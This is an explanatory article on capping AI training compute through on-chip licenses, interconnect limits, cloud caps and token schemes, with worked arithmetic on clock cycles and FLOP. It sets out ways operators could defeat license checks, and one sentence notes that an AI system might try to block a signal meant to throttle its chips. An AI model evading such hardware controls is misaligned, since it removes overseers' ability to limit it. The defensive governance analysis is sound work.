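# Time-Based Licensing and Metering of AI Chips, Compared with Network and Cloud Limits on Compute

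## What is being capped, and where a cap can be applied

A compute cap is a limit on how much calculation someone can do with the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most proposals aim at the largest training runs, which use a very large body of data to adjust billions of numbers inside a model. The cap can be applied on the chip itself, which would stop working when its allowance ran out unless its operator supplied a new license, a small digitally signed file or message that lets the chip do a stated amount of work. A cap can also be applied to the links between chips, or to customers' accounts with cloud companies. On-chip licensing of AI chips is still a proposal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and placed on-chip metering among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

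Policy researchers concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms can be copied and sent anywhere, while chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. As of 2023, high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule written for them need not affect many others. Compute can also be counted, which a numerical cap requires.

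### Chips, clusters, firmware and signatures

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once. The usual example in the literature is NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centers. A chip's work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and its speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

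A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. In training, each chip typically handles a share of the data, a share of the model, or both. After every small step, the chips must exchange their results and combine them into a single update to the model before the next step can begin. A long run repeats this exchange a great many times, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. O'Gara and colleagues say high-bandwidth connections are essential for training the most advanced systems with current techniques, and give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale.

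Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Because a manufacturer can replace firmware after the sale, an update could in principle add a license check to chips already in data centers. Many devices run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, a safeguard known as secure boot.

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature and the message belong together. The check fails if the message has been altered, and knowing the public key gives a forger no practical way to produce a valid signature. For chip licenses, the issuer, meaning the body or group of bodies that grants them, holds the private key. A chip with the matching public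 key in protected memory can therefore distinguish a genuine license from a counterfeit without contacting anyone.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of four factors:

**compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time**

Peak rate is the highest FLOP/s that one chip can reach. Utilization is the work the chips do during the run divided by the work they would have done at peak rate, so the equation holds by definition. Utilization falls below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other.

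A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40% utilization, does 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A single chip at the same utilization would need about 7,900 years, so developers of large models have to link many chips and keep them running for weeks. Halving the number of chips to 50,000 doubles the time to 58 days, as does a drop in utilization to 20% because of poor links between the chips.

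The total of 10²⁶ FLOP matches the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report larger training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the example cluster would pass in under three days. Any such threshold soon becomes outdated. The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the decade before O'Gara and colleagues wrote. If it kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would reach a threshold set at ten times the current maximum in about 20 months.

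### Which factor each cap touches

On-chip licenses limit each chip's time or work separately. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which the chip counts the cycles of its internal clock, so the license limits time. A meter that counted arithmetic operations would instead limit the chip's total work, which is the product of its rate, utilization and time.

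Suppose each license allows a chip to run for seven days. One round of licenses lets the example cluster do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the full run needs five rounds, or 500,000 licenses. If the issuer stopped after two rounds and the operator had no spare licenses, the run would halt a little short of halfway. The weakness of counting chip by chip is that the meter alone doesn't show what the chips are doing together. A hundred thousand chips use up their allowances in the same way whether they are working on one enormous model or on unrelated small jobs, so an issuer who cares about the difference needs another source of information.

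Interconnect limits, which cap how many chips may be linked or how fast they may exchange data, act on the number of chips in the equation. US regulators have suggested allowing groups of up to 256 accelerators with only a slow connection to the outside. At the rates used above, 256 chips would take about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But dividing the 100,000 chips into about 390 such groups would not reduce their total capacity. They could still do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second, spread over hundreds of separate jobs. This appeals to ordinary commercial users because they keep nearly all the computing capacity they paid for.

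An interconnect limit restricts the size of a single training run only as long as training needs fast links, and methods for training a model across distant sites over slower connections keep improving. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to most weaken limits on cluster size and attempts to verify what a cluster is working on, and to weaken licensing less. This follows from the identity, since a license draws down with each chip's use, however many sites the chips are spread across.

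Provider caps apply to a customer's recorded total. A cloud company already knows how many chips it rents to an account and for how long, and bills in chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours). The run in the example comes to about 69 million chip-hours. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 6.9 million chip-hours if the company assumes the same chip and 40% utilization. The company would need a lower chip-hour limit for a faster chip or a customer with higher utilization.

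A cap applied by a cloud provider doesn't require redesigning chips, and Ansari rates both billing records and the power to suspend an account as deployable now. Ansari rates limits on chip-to-chip links as "speculative" when the chip itself enforces them, and restrictions on cluster size enforced outside the chip as "near-term". But a provider can cap only the compute it supplies. If a customer splits a run evenly between two providers, each sees only half of it, and chips that a developer owns and houses itself don't appear in any provider's records.

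### Limiting and monitoring

Monitoring records how a chip is used, while limiting stops the use. A chip can count its own operations and send out a signed report of the count (an attestation) while it keeps working, leaving any response to a regulator, a court or a contracting party. If the chip instead halts when its allowance reaches zero, nobody has to respond. A faulty record may lead to an unnecessary inquiry, whereas a faulty limit can idle the machines of an operator who has done nothing wrong.

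The same component can both monitor a chip's use and enforce limits on it, which is one reason discussions of "metering" become confused. Ansari, who sorts mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, lists one proposed circuit under monitoring for its counter and again under enforcement for its ability to disable the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the functions separate. In its scheme, a chip's user makes claims about a workload that another party can check, such as the amount of computation in a training run. A periodically renewed "operating license" is a backup for cases where the owner obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or the user refuses a legally required check.

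### Offline licenses and online check-ins

The on-chip scheme is usually called offline licensing because the chip can verify a license with its stored public key, without a live connection to the issuer. In Petrie's main design, the operator can load several licenses in advance, and the chip starts the next one when the current allowance is used up. Chips kept off the internet could also be licensed if their owner collected their identification numbers and sent them to the regulator, in the simplest case by email.

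In an online check-in, the chip generates a new request containing a random number each time it starts. The owner forwards the request to the issuer, which signs it, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs another authorization. Because each authorization is tied to the random number in its request, the owner cannot use it twice. Petrie offers this method as a fallback for chips that lack secure memory for recording which licenses they have already used.

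In both versions, the issuer can stop a chip only by declining to grant more allowance, and the chip can keep working until it uses up what it has left. With offline licenses, the operator may also have unspent licenses in storage, which can keep the chip working for longer. Check-ins eliminate stored licenses and so shorten the time a chip can run after the issuer stops granting allowance. However, they make every restart depend on a timely answer from the issuer, for lawful operators as much as for smugglers.

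The license that a chip reads is separate from an export license, which is a government permit to ship goods abroad. Although the two ideas share a history, a chip could need either license, both or neither.

### Where the proposal came from

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required an export license for chips above set performance levels and for computers containing them, with a presumption that officials would refuse most applications. In terms of the identity, controls of this kind act on peak rate and the number of chips. For example, the rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) of double-precision capacity, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, regardless of how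 long it runs.

Controls at the point of sale don't cover what happens to a chip afterwards. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The paper also said that, at the time, there was no widely deployed technical means of stopping an unauthorized party from using a chip once it had left the country.

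By then, the Commerce Department had asked for public comment at the end of its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau asked how cloud companies would identify a customer who was developing a large model of potential concern, and what further rules might be needed. It also invited technical solutions that would keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers. Its example was the group of up to 256 accelerators, with traffic to the outside held to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Products with a sound mechanism could then be exempt from the controls, which gave chip companies a commercial reason to take an interest. Petrie cites the October 2022 rule for this request, but the wording is in the October 2023 revision, and CNAS traces it there too.

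The officials had named two of the three places where a cap can be applied, the cloud account and the link between chips. They also asked for other hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models, but did not mention licenses that expire. Two reports of January 2024 proposed licensing. In the CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, if the rules required an operating license, the license was current. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, and suggested that firmware updates could deliver an early version to exported chips in the meantime.

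The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, took its subtitle from the heading of the government's question. They described a fixed set of chips with restricted outside links, and a scheme they called offline licensing, which consists of a license, a meter and an action that throttles the chip. The idea had a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions. Later in 2024, Petrie turned the two groups' outline into a specific design that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update.

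## How a chip receives and spends an allowance

An operator who wants more computing than the issuer has granted can try to forge a license, use a genuine one twice, or copy it onto other chips. Designers have proposed several ways to prevent this, and the choice among them determines what a chip must store, how often its operator must contact the issuer, and whether allowance can move from one chip to another.

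### Licenses signed in advance

CNAS compares a chip's operating license to the product key that unlocks paid software. A product key usually works indefinitely, but a chip license has to run out. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the license is a small file with four parts: a device ID that identifies the one chip that can use the license, a license ID that serves as a serial number, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and the issuer's digital signature over the rest of the file. The sample license in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is almost exactly a week for a chip that runs at 1.65 billion cycles per second.

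Once secure boot has confirmed that the firmware is genuine, the chip works through a loop:

1. The chip looks in its local memory for a license. A license passes if its device ID matches the chip's own, its license ID is higher than any the chip has used before, the number of cycles is reasonable, and the signature matches both the contents and the issuer's public key.
2. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, requests more licenses and does no computing until it receives a valid one.
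3. If a license passes, the chip writes the license ID to secure memory and then adds the licensed cycles to its meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The order of events in step 3 protects the issuer. If the chip filled its meter before writing to memory, an operator who could block the write would get a full license's worth of work and could then use the license again.

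Unused licenses do not need this protection. The operator can keep them in ordinary memory, and a thief gains nothing by copying them because each one works on only one chip.

The signature prevents forgery and editing, such as changing the allowance from 10¹⁵ cycles to 10¹⁸. Petrie's scheme stores the issuer's public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature stops anyone from substituting a different key. The scheme therefore depends on two private keys. Someone who stole the issuer's key could write licenses at will, while someone with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that contains another public key or omits the license check.

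Only the issuer can produce a license with a valid signature, so the check that the number of cycles is reasonable mostly catches the issuer's own mistakes, such as a negative number that the meter might read as a very large positive one.

The license ID prevents reuse. The chip needs to store only one number, the highest ID it has used. If that number is 5, the chip rejects licenses 1 to 5 and accepts license 6. It would also accept license 8, but licenses 6 and 7 would then be worthless, so the operator has to use licenses in order. O'Gara and colleagues describe a slightly looser rule, in which the chip rejects any ID lower than the one it used last. Taken literally, that rule would let an operator keep reusing the latest license. Petrie's version prevents this by requiring each new ID to be strictly higher than the last.

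This protection fails if someone can change the stored number back to an earlier one. Someone with physical access to the hardware can usually rewrite standard flash memory, and having the chip sign its record doesn't help much. An operator could copy the signed record while it still shows license 4 as the latest, run license 5 to the end, restore the old copy, and run license 5 again, because the old copy's signature would still be valid. Petrie proposes a counter that can only go up, built from eFuses, which are tiny links in the chip that cannot be restored after they blow. Firmware protection already uses such counters to keep owners from going back to an older version.

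A chip's secure memory may limit how many licenses it can use. Petrie estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license uses up one bit, 100 bits would cover 100 weekly licenses, or a little under two years, so a chip with a longer working life would need larger licenses. NVIDIA's documentation implies that the H100 has the right kind of secure memory, because the chip can block old firmware, but Petrie could not tell how much of it is free.

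Reboots make the shortage worse. The meter loses its count when the power goes off, so an operator who restarts a chip three days into a seven-day license loses the other four. The chip then uses up another license and another bit to start again. To save the remaining allowance safely, it would need memory that only the chip can rewrite. Otherwise the operator could restore an old meter reading in the same way as an old license record.

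The device ID stops an operator from using one license on thousands of chips. The owner must be able to read the ID to request licenses for the right chip, but must not be able to change it. A chip that lacks an ID can generate a random one and keep it in secure memory. If a chip fails, its unspent licenses are useless, and the operator has to ask the issuer for new ones for the replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

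With this secure storage, contact with the issuer can be infrequent and slow. The data center has to send out only a list of device IDs, unless the issuer also asks for attestations that the chips have used their earlier licenses.

### Licenses granted on request

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) replaces the record of used licenses with a version of the online check-in that the 2024 paper kept as a fallback. Each request includes a nonce, a number used only once. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread throughout the chip, mainly to make tampering harder, and each runs its own check-in.

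A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner will typically pass to the issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs a license valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the license against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the license is valid, adds the licensed amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it authorizes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the essential logic it controls, which might do additions or route data between parts of the chip. Once enough blocks have stopped their logic, the chip's results become useless.

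Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the controls that stop a train if the driver lets go. An alternative is to let chips run freely and send an "off" signal to any that should stop, but this works only if the signal arrives. Petrie objects that nobody can reliably reach a chip in an unknown location that has physical shielding and no internet connection, which is how a smuggler would want to keep it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose chips that slow down when they receive a danger signal, but acknowledge that an AI system or a hostile person may try to intercept or block a signal from outside.

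With either kind of license, an operator who blocks the issuer's messages only makes the chips stop sooner. But an honest operator who loses contact with the issuer also ends up with idle chips.

A license for an old nonce fails, so an operator could reuse a license only if a block produced the same nonce again. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. In his example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licenses a day for five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10¹² licenses, although the paper's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. The chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed is about 10⁻²⁶. An operator can get new nonces by restarting chips, but even at a billion nonces per second, finding a match would take about three billion years on average.

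These odds hold only if the nonces are random. Each block would generate them with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably. The oscillator can take as few as 70 transistors. An attacker who could bias the generator into repeating nonces could reuse old licenses, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists a secure random number generator among the requirements for a related design, in which a separate processor checks what the AI chip does.

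Because random number generators are hard to verify, Petrie would have some blocks use a counter instead. These blocks form each nonce by joining a permanent block ID to the number of licenses they have used so far. They store the count in antifuses, which are memory cells that a chip can write once and never erase. Daily licenses over five years would take about 2,000 bits. This design again depends on protected memory, and writing to an antifuse also takes a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker disabled that supply, the count might stop increasing and the nonce might repeat.

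The nonce also replaces the device ID, because a license for one block's nonce won't work on any other block. But a random nonce doesn't reveal which chip produced it. An operator with 1,000 approved chips could mix in requests from smuggled chips, and the issuer couldn't tell them apart. The issuer could limit how many licenses each operator receives, but this would cap only the total allowance, not control which chips get it. To control that, the issuer would need separate evidence of each chip's identity, such as a signed attestation. Blocks with counters largely avoid the problem because their nonces contain a permanent ID, and the resulting license works only on the block with that ID. Petrie leaves the issuer's decisions outside the scope of the paper.

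If someone steals the private key, the manufacturer's ability to respond depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. The 2024 design keeps the public key in firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update. The 2025 design fixes it in the circuit, which prevents accidental or deliberate misconfiguration but also makes the key impossible to replace. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. The main version of the block stores no secrets, so an attacker has nothing to extract from the chip.

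Requests also have to leave the data center. Petrie estimates that the nonces from one chip take up about 10 kilobytes. That is right for around 600 blocks at 16 bytes each, but the paper also considers 10,000 blocks, which would take 160 kilobytes. Even at 10 kilobytes per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send a gigabyte in every round. Petrie notes that sending this data out could raise fears of leaks, especially at data centers with no internet connection. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an inspector would struggle to tell whether the messages also carried part of a stolen AI model.

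Restarts also burden the issuer, because it can't sign replies to nonces that don't exist yet. If a cluster of 100,000 chips lost power and each chip had 1,000 blocks, the issuer would have to sign 100 million licenses before the whole cluster could run again.

### Tokens that chips spend

Both of Petrie's designs tie an allowance to a particular piece of hardware. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, explored looser arrangements in the post *Crypto-fed Computation*. In these schemes, chips would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys or tokens and would slow down or stop without it. Aguirre describes them as sketches by a non-specialist and expects that better ones exist or could be invented.

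In the "coin-fed" scheme, a set of chips has a wallet on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. The issuer deposits tokens, and the chips hold the private key needed to spend them. Before doing a given number of operations, a chip must "burn" a matching number of tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. When the wallet is empty, the chips stop until someone deposits more. The ledger shows which tokens are genuine and which have already been spent, so it largely serves the same purpose as the signatures and serial numbers in Petrie's designs.

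It is hard to prove to the chip that the burn has happened, because the operator may control the network that carries the chip's transaction. Aguirre points out that someone could intercept the message and return a fake confirmation, which would give the chip free computation, and he leaves the problem open. This is a form of double-spending, where someone uses the same token more than once. The chip counts the token as burned, but on the real ledger it is still in the wallet and can be used for another fake burn.

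A more complex chip could track the ledger itself, but the operator would still relay every update and could supply an outdated or invented version. Alternatively, a trusted outside party could check the ledger and send the chip a signed receipt for that burn, though the receipt would then be a license and the party that signed it an issuer.

In the "continuous signed message exchange", which has no ledger, a hardware controller supervises one or more computing cores, and each device has a private key that only it can read. The core sends a signed request for permission to do a certain number of further operations, and the controller grants or refuses it. This is close to Petrie's request-and-reply design, but here the core signs its requests, so the controller can tell which core sent them. The drawback is that every chip holds a secret that an attacker may try to extract. Aguirre worries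 more about the software that handles the core's messages, which would have to be provably secure against tampering. He doesn't specify how to stop an operator from recording one grant of permission and replaying it, though a nonce in each request would prevent this.

The "many keys" scheme uses a hash function and needs no ledger or signatures. A hash function turns any input into a short, fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. The issuer picks a random string of text and a set of secret random numbers, then hashes the string combined with each number. The manufacturer builds the string and the hashes into the chip, where each hash stands for a certain number of operations. The operator unlocks those operations by supplying the secret number that produces the matching hash. The chip must then permanently erase or disable that hash so that the number won't work again.

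Under this scheme, the factory fixes the total amount of work a chip can ever do. Aguirre accepts that this is less flexible but thinks the simplicity could be a strength. The chip would need little storage: one key a day for five years takes 1,825 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 58 kilobytes, plus a permanent mark for each one used. Every chip would need its own set of hashes, since otherwise a single leaked key would unlock them all. For a million chips, the issuer would have to store 1.8 billion keys or be able to regenerate them.

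One of Petrie's alternative security blocks also relies on secrets stored in advance, but a single store supports many licenses. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each nonce specifies which bits a valid license must contain. If a license contains 50 bits, 100 licenses reveal at most half of the store. At one license a month, those 100 licenses would cover five years, with some left over for restarts.

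Aguirre also describes a system that combines the token wallet, the controller and the stored keys. The chip burns tokens and sends the controller a request that includes a hash of the burn. The controller finds the burn on the ledger, compares the hashes, and returns a signed message with the keys for the corresponding amount of work. This deals with fake confirmations by moving the check off the chip. But once the chip needs the controller's permission to run, the tokens are no longer needed to control it.

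In a comment below the post, Aguirre agrees that the ledger isn't essential. He wants it as a public record of how much computing the chips have done, and says that trading the tokens is "not at all important to the core idea." The record would be most useful if one body monitored computing and another granted permission, because the first could follow the tokens without relying on the second's files.

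### Pooling and trading allowance

Tokens would still have practical advantages for operators. Suppose a company has week-long licenses for 1,000 chips and 50 of the chips fail on the first day. If each license works on only one chip, the company loses nearly 50 chip-weeks of allowance unless the issuer replaces the licenses. If the company instead holds tokens in a shared wallet, it can spend them on whichever chips still work. A restart also does less harm, because the ledger keeps the balance and the operator can lose only the allowance that a chip has drawn but not yet used.

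Aguirre imagines a market between companies in which whoever can compute most cheaply sells computation in exchange for tokens. He also suggests tokens that nobody can use before a set date, whose price would indicate what people expect computing to cost by then. The same system could support what he calls a "reverse cloud," in which a manufacturer leases out hardware for very little and charges for the computation. He is unsure how useful any of this would be.

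Compute is harder to trade in a market because it isn't worth the same everywhere. *Compute As Money* (2025) observes that cloud credits are easy to divide but not interchangeable, because hardware varies widely and even identical chips perform differently depending on their network, memory and location. If a token allowed 10¹⁵ clock cycles on any chip, its owner could triple its value by moving it to a chip that did three times as much work per cycle. To prevent this, each model of chip would have to use up tokens at its own rate.

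Chips that share a wallet also need a working connection to the ledger every time they burn a token. If two chips try to burn the same token at once, the ledger has to determine which request came first, and both chips have to wait for the result. Chips could burn tokens in larger batches to reduce the number of transactions, but even an isolated data center, which could run for weeks on stored licenses, would need some way to exchange messages with the ledger.

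The most serious drawback of tradable tokens is that the issuer has less control over who does the computing. An issuer can decline to license a smuggled chip, but if tokens are freely tradable, the smuggler can buy them from a company that the issuer trusts. Trading would also undermine a cap on the largest training runs. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and an issuer grants 100 companies 10²⁴ FLOP each. A company that bought all the other companies' tokens could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the cap, if it had enough chips to finish in a reasonable time. The ledger would record the purchases, but the issuer could identify the buyer only if it knew who owned each wallet. To prevent such purchases, the issuer would have to approve every transfer, which would remove much of the flexibility that trading provides.

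Licenses that each work on only one chip don't rule out this kind of accumulation, because the company could rent the other firms' chips with their licenses included. But it would then have to train the model on machines with 100 different owners, which is much harder than buying tokens.

An issuer could offer most of the benefits of pooling without any tokens. It could keep a balance for each operator and sign ordinary licenses against it for whichever approved chips the operator chose to run. The operator could shift allowance away from broken or idle chips, as long as it had not yet requested licenses for them. The issuer would control the remaining balance and could freeze it.

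FLI's proposals since 2024 rely on direct permission instead of tokens. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to BIS*, suggested that an authority could grant the computing cycles needed for large training runs. They also reported a demonstration by FLI and the startup Mithril Security in which the owner of an AI model could lease it to someone else, measure how much computing it used, and shut it off. The demonstration ran on Intel central processors and controlled only the leased model, not the rest of the machine. Chaudhry and Klein cautioned that it might not be deployable as it stood, because of its performance and because it did not yet withstand some hardware attacks.

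Aguirre gives his own later version in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. A "governor" would license a limited amount of training or use at a time, and if the increments were small enough, the permission would be almost continuous. The essay's *Appendixes* would require regular permission for fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s. The governor would receive usage data and requests for more computation, so the proposal resembles Petrie's exchange of nonces and licenses.

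The table compares Petrie's two main designs with the coin-fed scheme.

| | License signed in advance | License granted on request | Coin-fed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure memory** | Needed for the device ID and the highest license ID used | None that the chip must rewrite; the counter variant needs about 2,000 write-once bits | Needed to keep the wallet's private key secret |
| **Contact with the issuer** | Occasional, since the operator can store licenses | After every power-on and before each allowance runs out | None while the wallet has tokens, but every burn needs contact with the ledger |
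| **Transferability** | None; each license fits one chip | None; each license fits one security block | Between chips that share a wallet, and between owners if the rules permit |
| **Effect of a reboot** | The operator loses the rest of the current license, and the chip starts the next one | The allowance drops to zero, and the chip waits for the issuer | Unburned tokens remain, but the operator may lose work already paid for |

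## What the meter counts

Every license adds to a chip's allowance, and the designers have to choose the unit. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles, while the security blocks in his 2025 design count operations. RAND's 2024 report on offline licensing also suggested hours, energy and several kinds of data traffic, in a list that O'Gara and colleagues reproduce. Two operators with equal allowances in the same unit can do very different amounts of AI work.

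### Calendar time and powered-on time

The simplest allowance is an expiry date. A license that runs until June 30 requires a trusted clock but no record of what the chip does. A chip in a warehouse uses up its allowance as quickly as one that trains a model continuously, so calendar time overcounts use when chips are waiting for installation or repair. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that expiry dates prevent operators from stockpiling licenses and then using them all at once. Without an expiry date, an unused license for a number of cycles or operations would stay valid indefinitely.

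Powered-on time leaves out storage and shipping but includes every hour that a chip sits idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers a similar unit, active chip-hours, as a way for inspectors to account for a country's compute. To convert hours into work, the inspectors would cautiously assume that the operator used the chips efficiently, but many operators don't. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a review of several large clusters inside NVIDIA, where the training jobs that reported their efficiency averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, below the healthy range of 35% to 50%. An inspector who assumed 50% would have overestimated the work by a factor of 2.5.

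### Clock cycles

A chip's clock is an electrical signal that switches on and off more than a billion times a second, and the circuits advance one step with each cycle. Petrie gives four reasons for counting these cycles:

1. They are the closest stand-in for the time a chip spends in use, which is a simple quantity to write rules about.
2. His design only has to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need a detailed picture of what they are doing.
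3. All AI chips can keep track of their clock cycles.
4. A chip probably has several clocks, and it could compare them to detect tampering.

The third reason matters because some chips lack more specialized counters. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI devices, aimed to measure arithmetic and memory use, but the devices couldn't supply all the necessary readings, so it ran the same programs on a workstation graphics card instead.

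A license lasts for its number of cycles divided by the chip's clock speed. At 1.7 billion cycles per second (1.7 GHz), Petrie's example license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. But chips slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power, and can change speed several times a second. Pedersen and colleagues sampled an H100's clock 1,000 times a second during a long series of large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training. The speed varied between 1.20 and 1.56 GHz and averaged 1.35 GHz.

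| Clock speed | Example | How long 10¹⁵ cycles last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98 GHz | Top speed of most of an H100 | 5.8 days |
| 1.83 GHz | Top speed of the H100's matrix-multiplication circuits in common AI formats | 6.3 days |
| 1.70 GHz | Round figure | 6.8 days |
| 1.35 GHz | Average for an H100 under a heavy load | 8.6 days |

Heavy work slows a chip's clock, so a license could last almost three days longer on a chip training a large model than on a lightly loaded chip running at top speed. Cycle counts therefore measure time only roughly, and an issuer couldn't predict exactly when a chip would need its next license.

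Idle periods also make a license's duration uncertain, because Petrie describes the meter as counting down while the chip is "in use" but doesn't define the term. Suppose a chip works at 1.7 GHz for half of each day and is idle for the other half. If its clock keeps running at full speed while idle, the license still lasts 6.8 days. If the clock stops, the license lasts 13.6 days. If the clock drops to a fifth of its normal speed, the average is 1.02 GHz and the license lasts about 11 days.

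### Why equal cycles don't mean equal work

O'Gara and colleagues describe clock cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations in training. The proxy works only if the chip type, number format and utilization stay the same.

Number formats that use fewer bits per number are less precise but faster, because the same hardware can process more numbers at once. An H100 has 132 processing units that can each do 4,096 FLOP per cycle in the 16-bit format FP16, or about 541,000 for the whole chip. NVIDIA's newer GB200 GPU has 148 units that can each do 8,192, or about 1.2 million in total. The table uses Pedersen and colleagues' figures to show the most work each chip could do with one license for 10¹⁵ cycles.

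| Number format | H100 | GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (32-bit storage, reduced precision) | 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| NVFP4 (4 bits) | No native support | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The largest figure is about 18 times the smallest. In practice the gaps are narrower. On the GB200, NVFP4 should be eight times as fast as TF32, but in tests with large matrices it was about six times as fast. Chips also fall short of their advertised peak speeds. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of training on supercomputers, reports that three types of chip sustained at most 65%, 82% and 90% of those speeds, even for simple matrix multiplications.

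An issuer could grant fewer cycles to faster types of chip, but the work done per cycle also depends on the number format, which operators can change in software. To be sure of staying under a FLOP cap, the issuer would have to assume the fastest format. A company that trained in FP16 on GB200 GPUs would then get at most a quarter of the work the issuer counted against it. A cycle license can therefore set a reliable upper limit on a chip's work, but it gives a poor estimate of how much work the chip does.

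### Arithmetic operations

Counting operations comes closest to the FLOP thresholds that governments have used. It also ignores idle time, so cycles that chips spend waiting for data don't use up the operator's license.

AI chips do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers with a single instruction. A meter can count these instructions and multiply by the number of operations in each, but the multiplier varies. *Pagoda* uses 2,048 for a chip from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, while Pedersen and colleagues give 8,192 for the basic tensor instruction on the older Volta generation. A meter with the wrong multiplier would miscount the operations in every instruction by the same factor.

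The rules must also state which arithmetic counts. A meter that counted only floating-point operations (FLOP) would miss operations on whole numbers, which chips can also use for AI. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak rate of NVIDIA's A100 as 624 trillion operations per second for 8-bit whole numbers, twice its rate for 16-bit floating-point numbers. The 2023 US executive order covered both kinds of operation, and RAND's list has a separate entry for each.

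Operation counts can also help identify AI workloads. Ansari notes that AI programs have an unusually high ratio of multiply-and-add operations to total instructions. But matrix multiplication dominates both training a model and using it, so the ratio doesn't distinguish a company training a model from one using a model to answer customers' questions.

Overcounting happens because chips do some operations more than once. During training, a chip can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, the operations that training the model requires, from hardware FLOP, the operations the chips carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a developer who reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the legal limit were 1.2 ×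 10²⁵, the run would be within it only if the limit applied to model FLOP.

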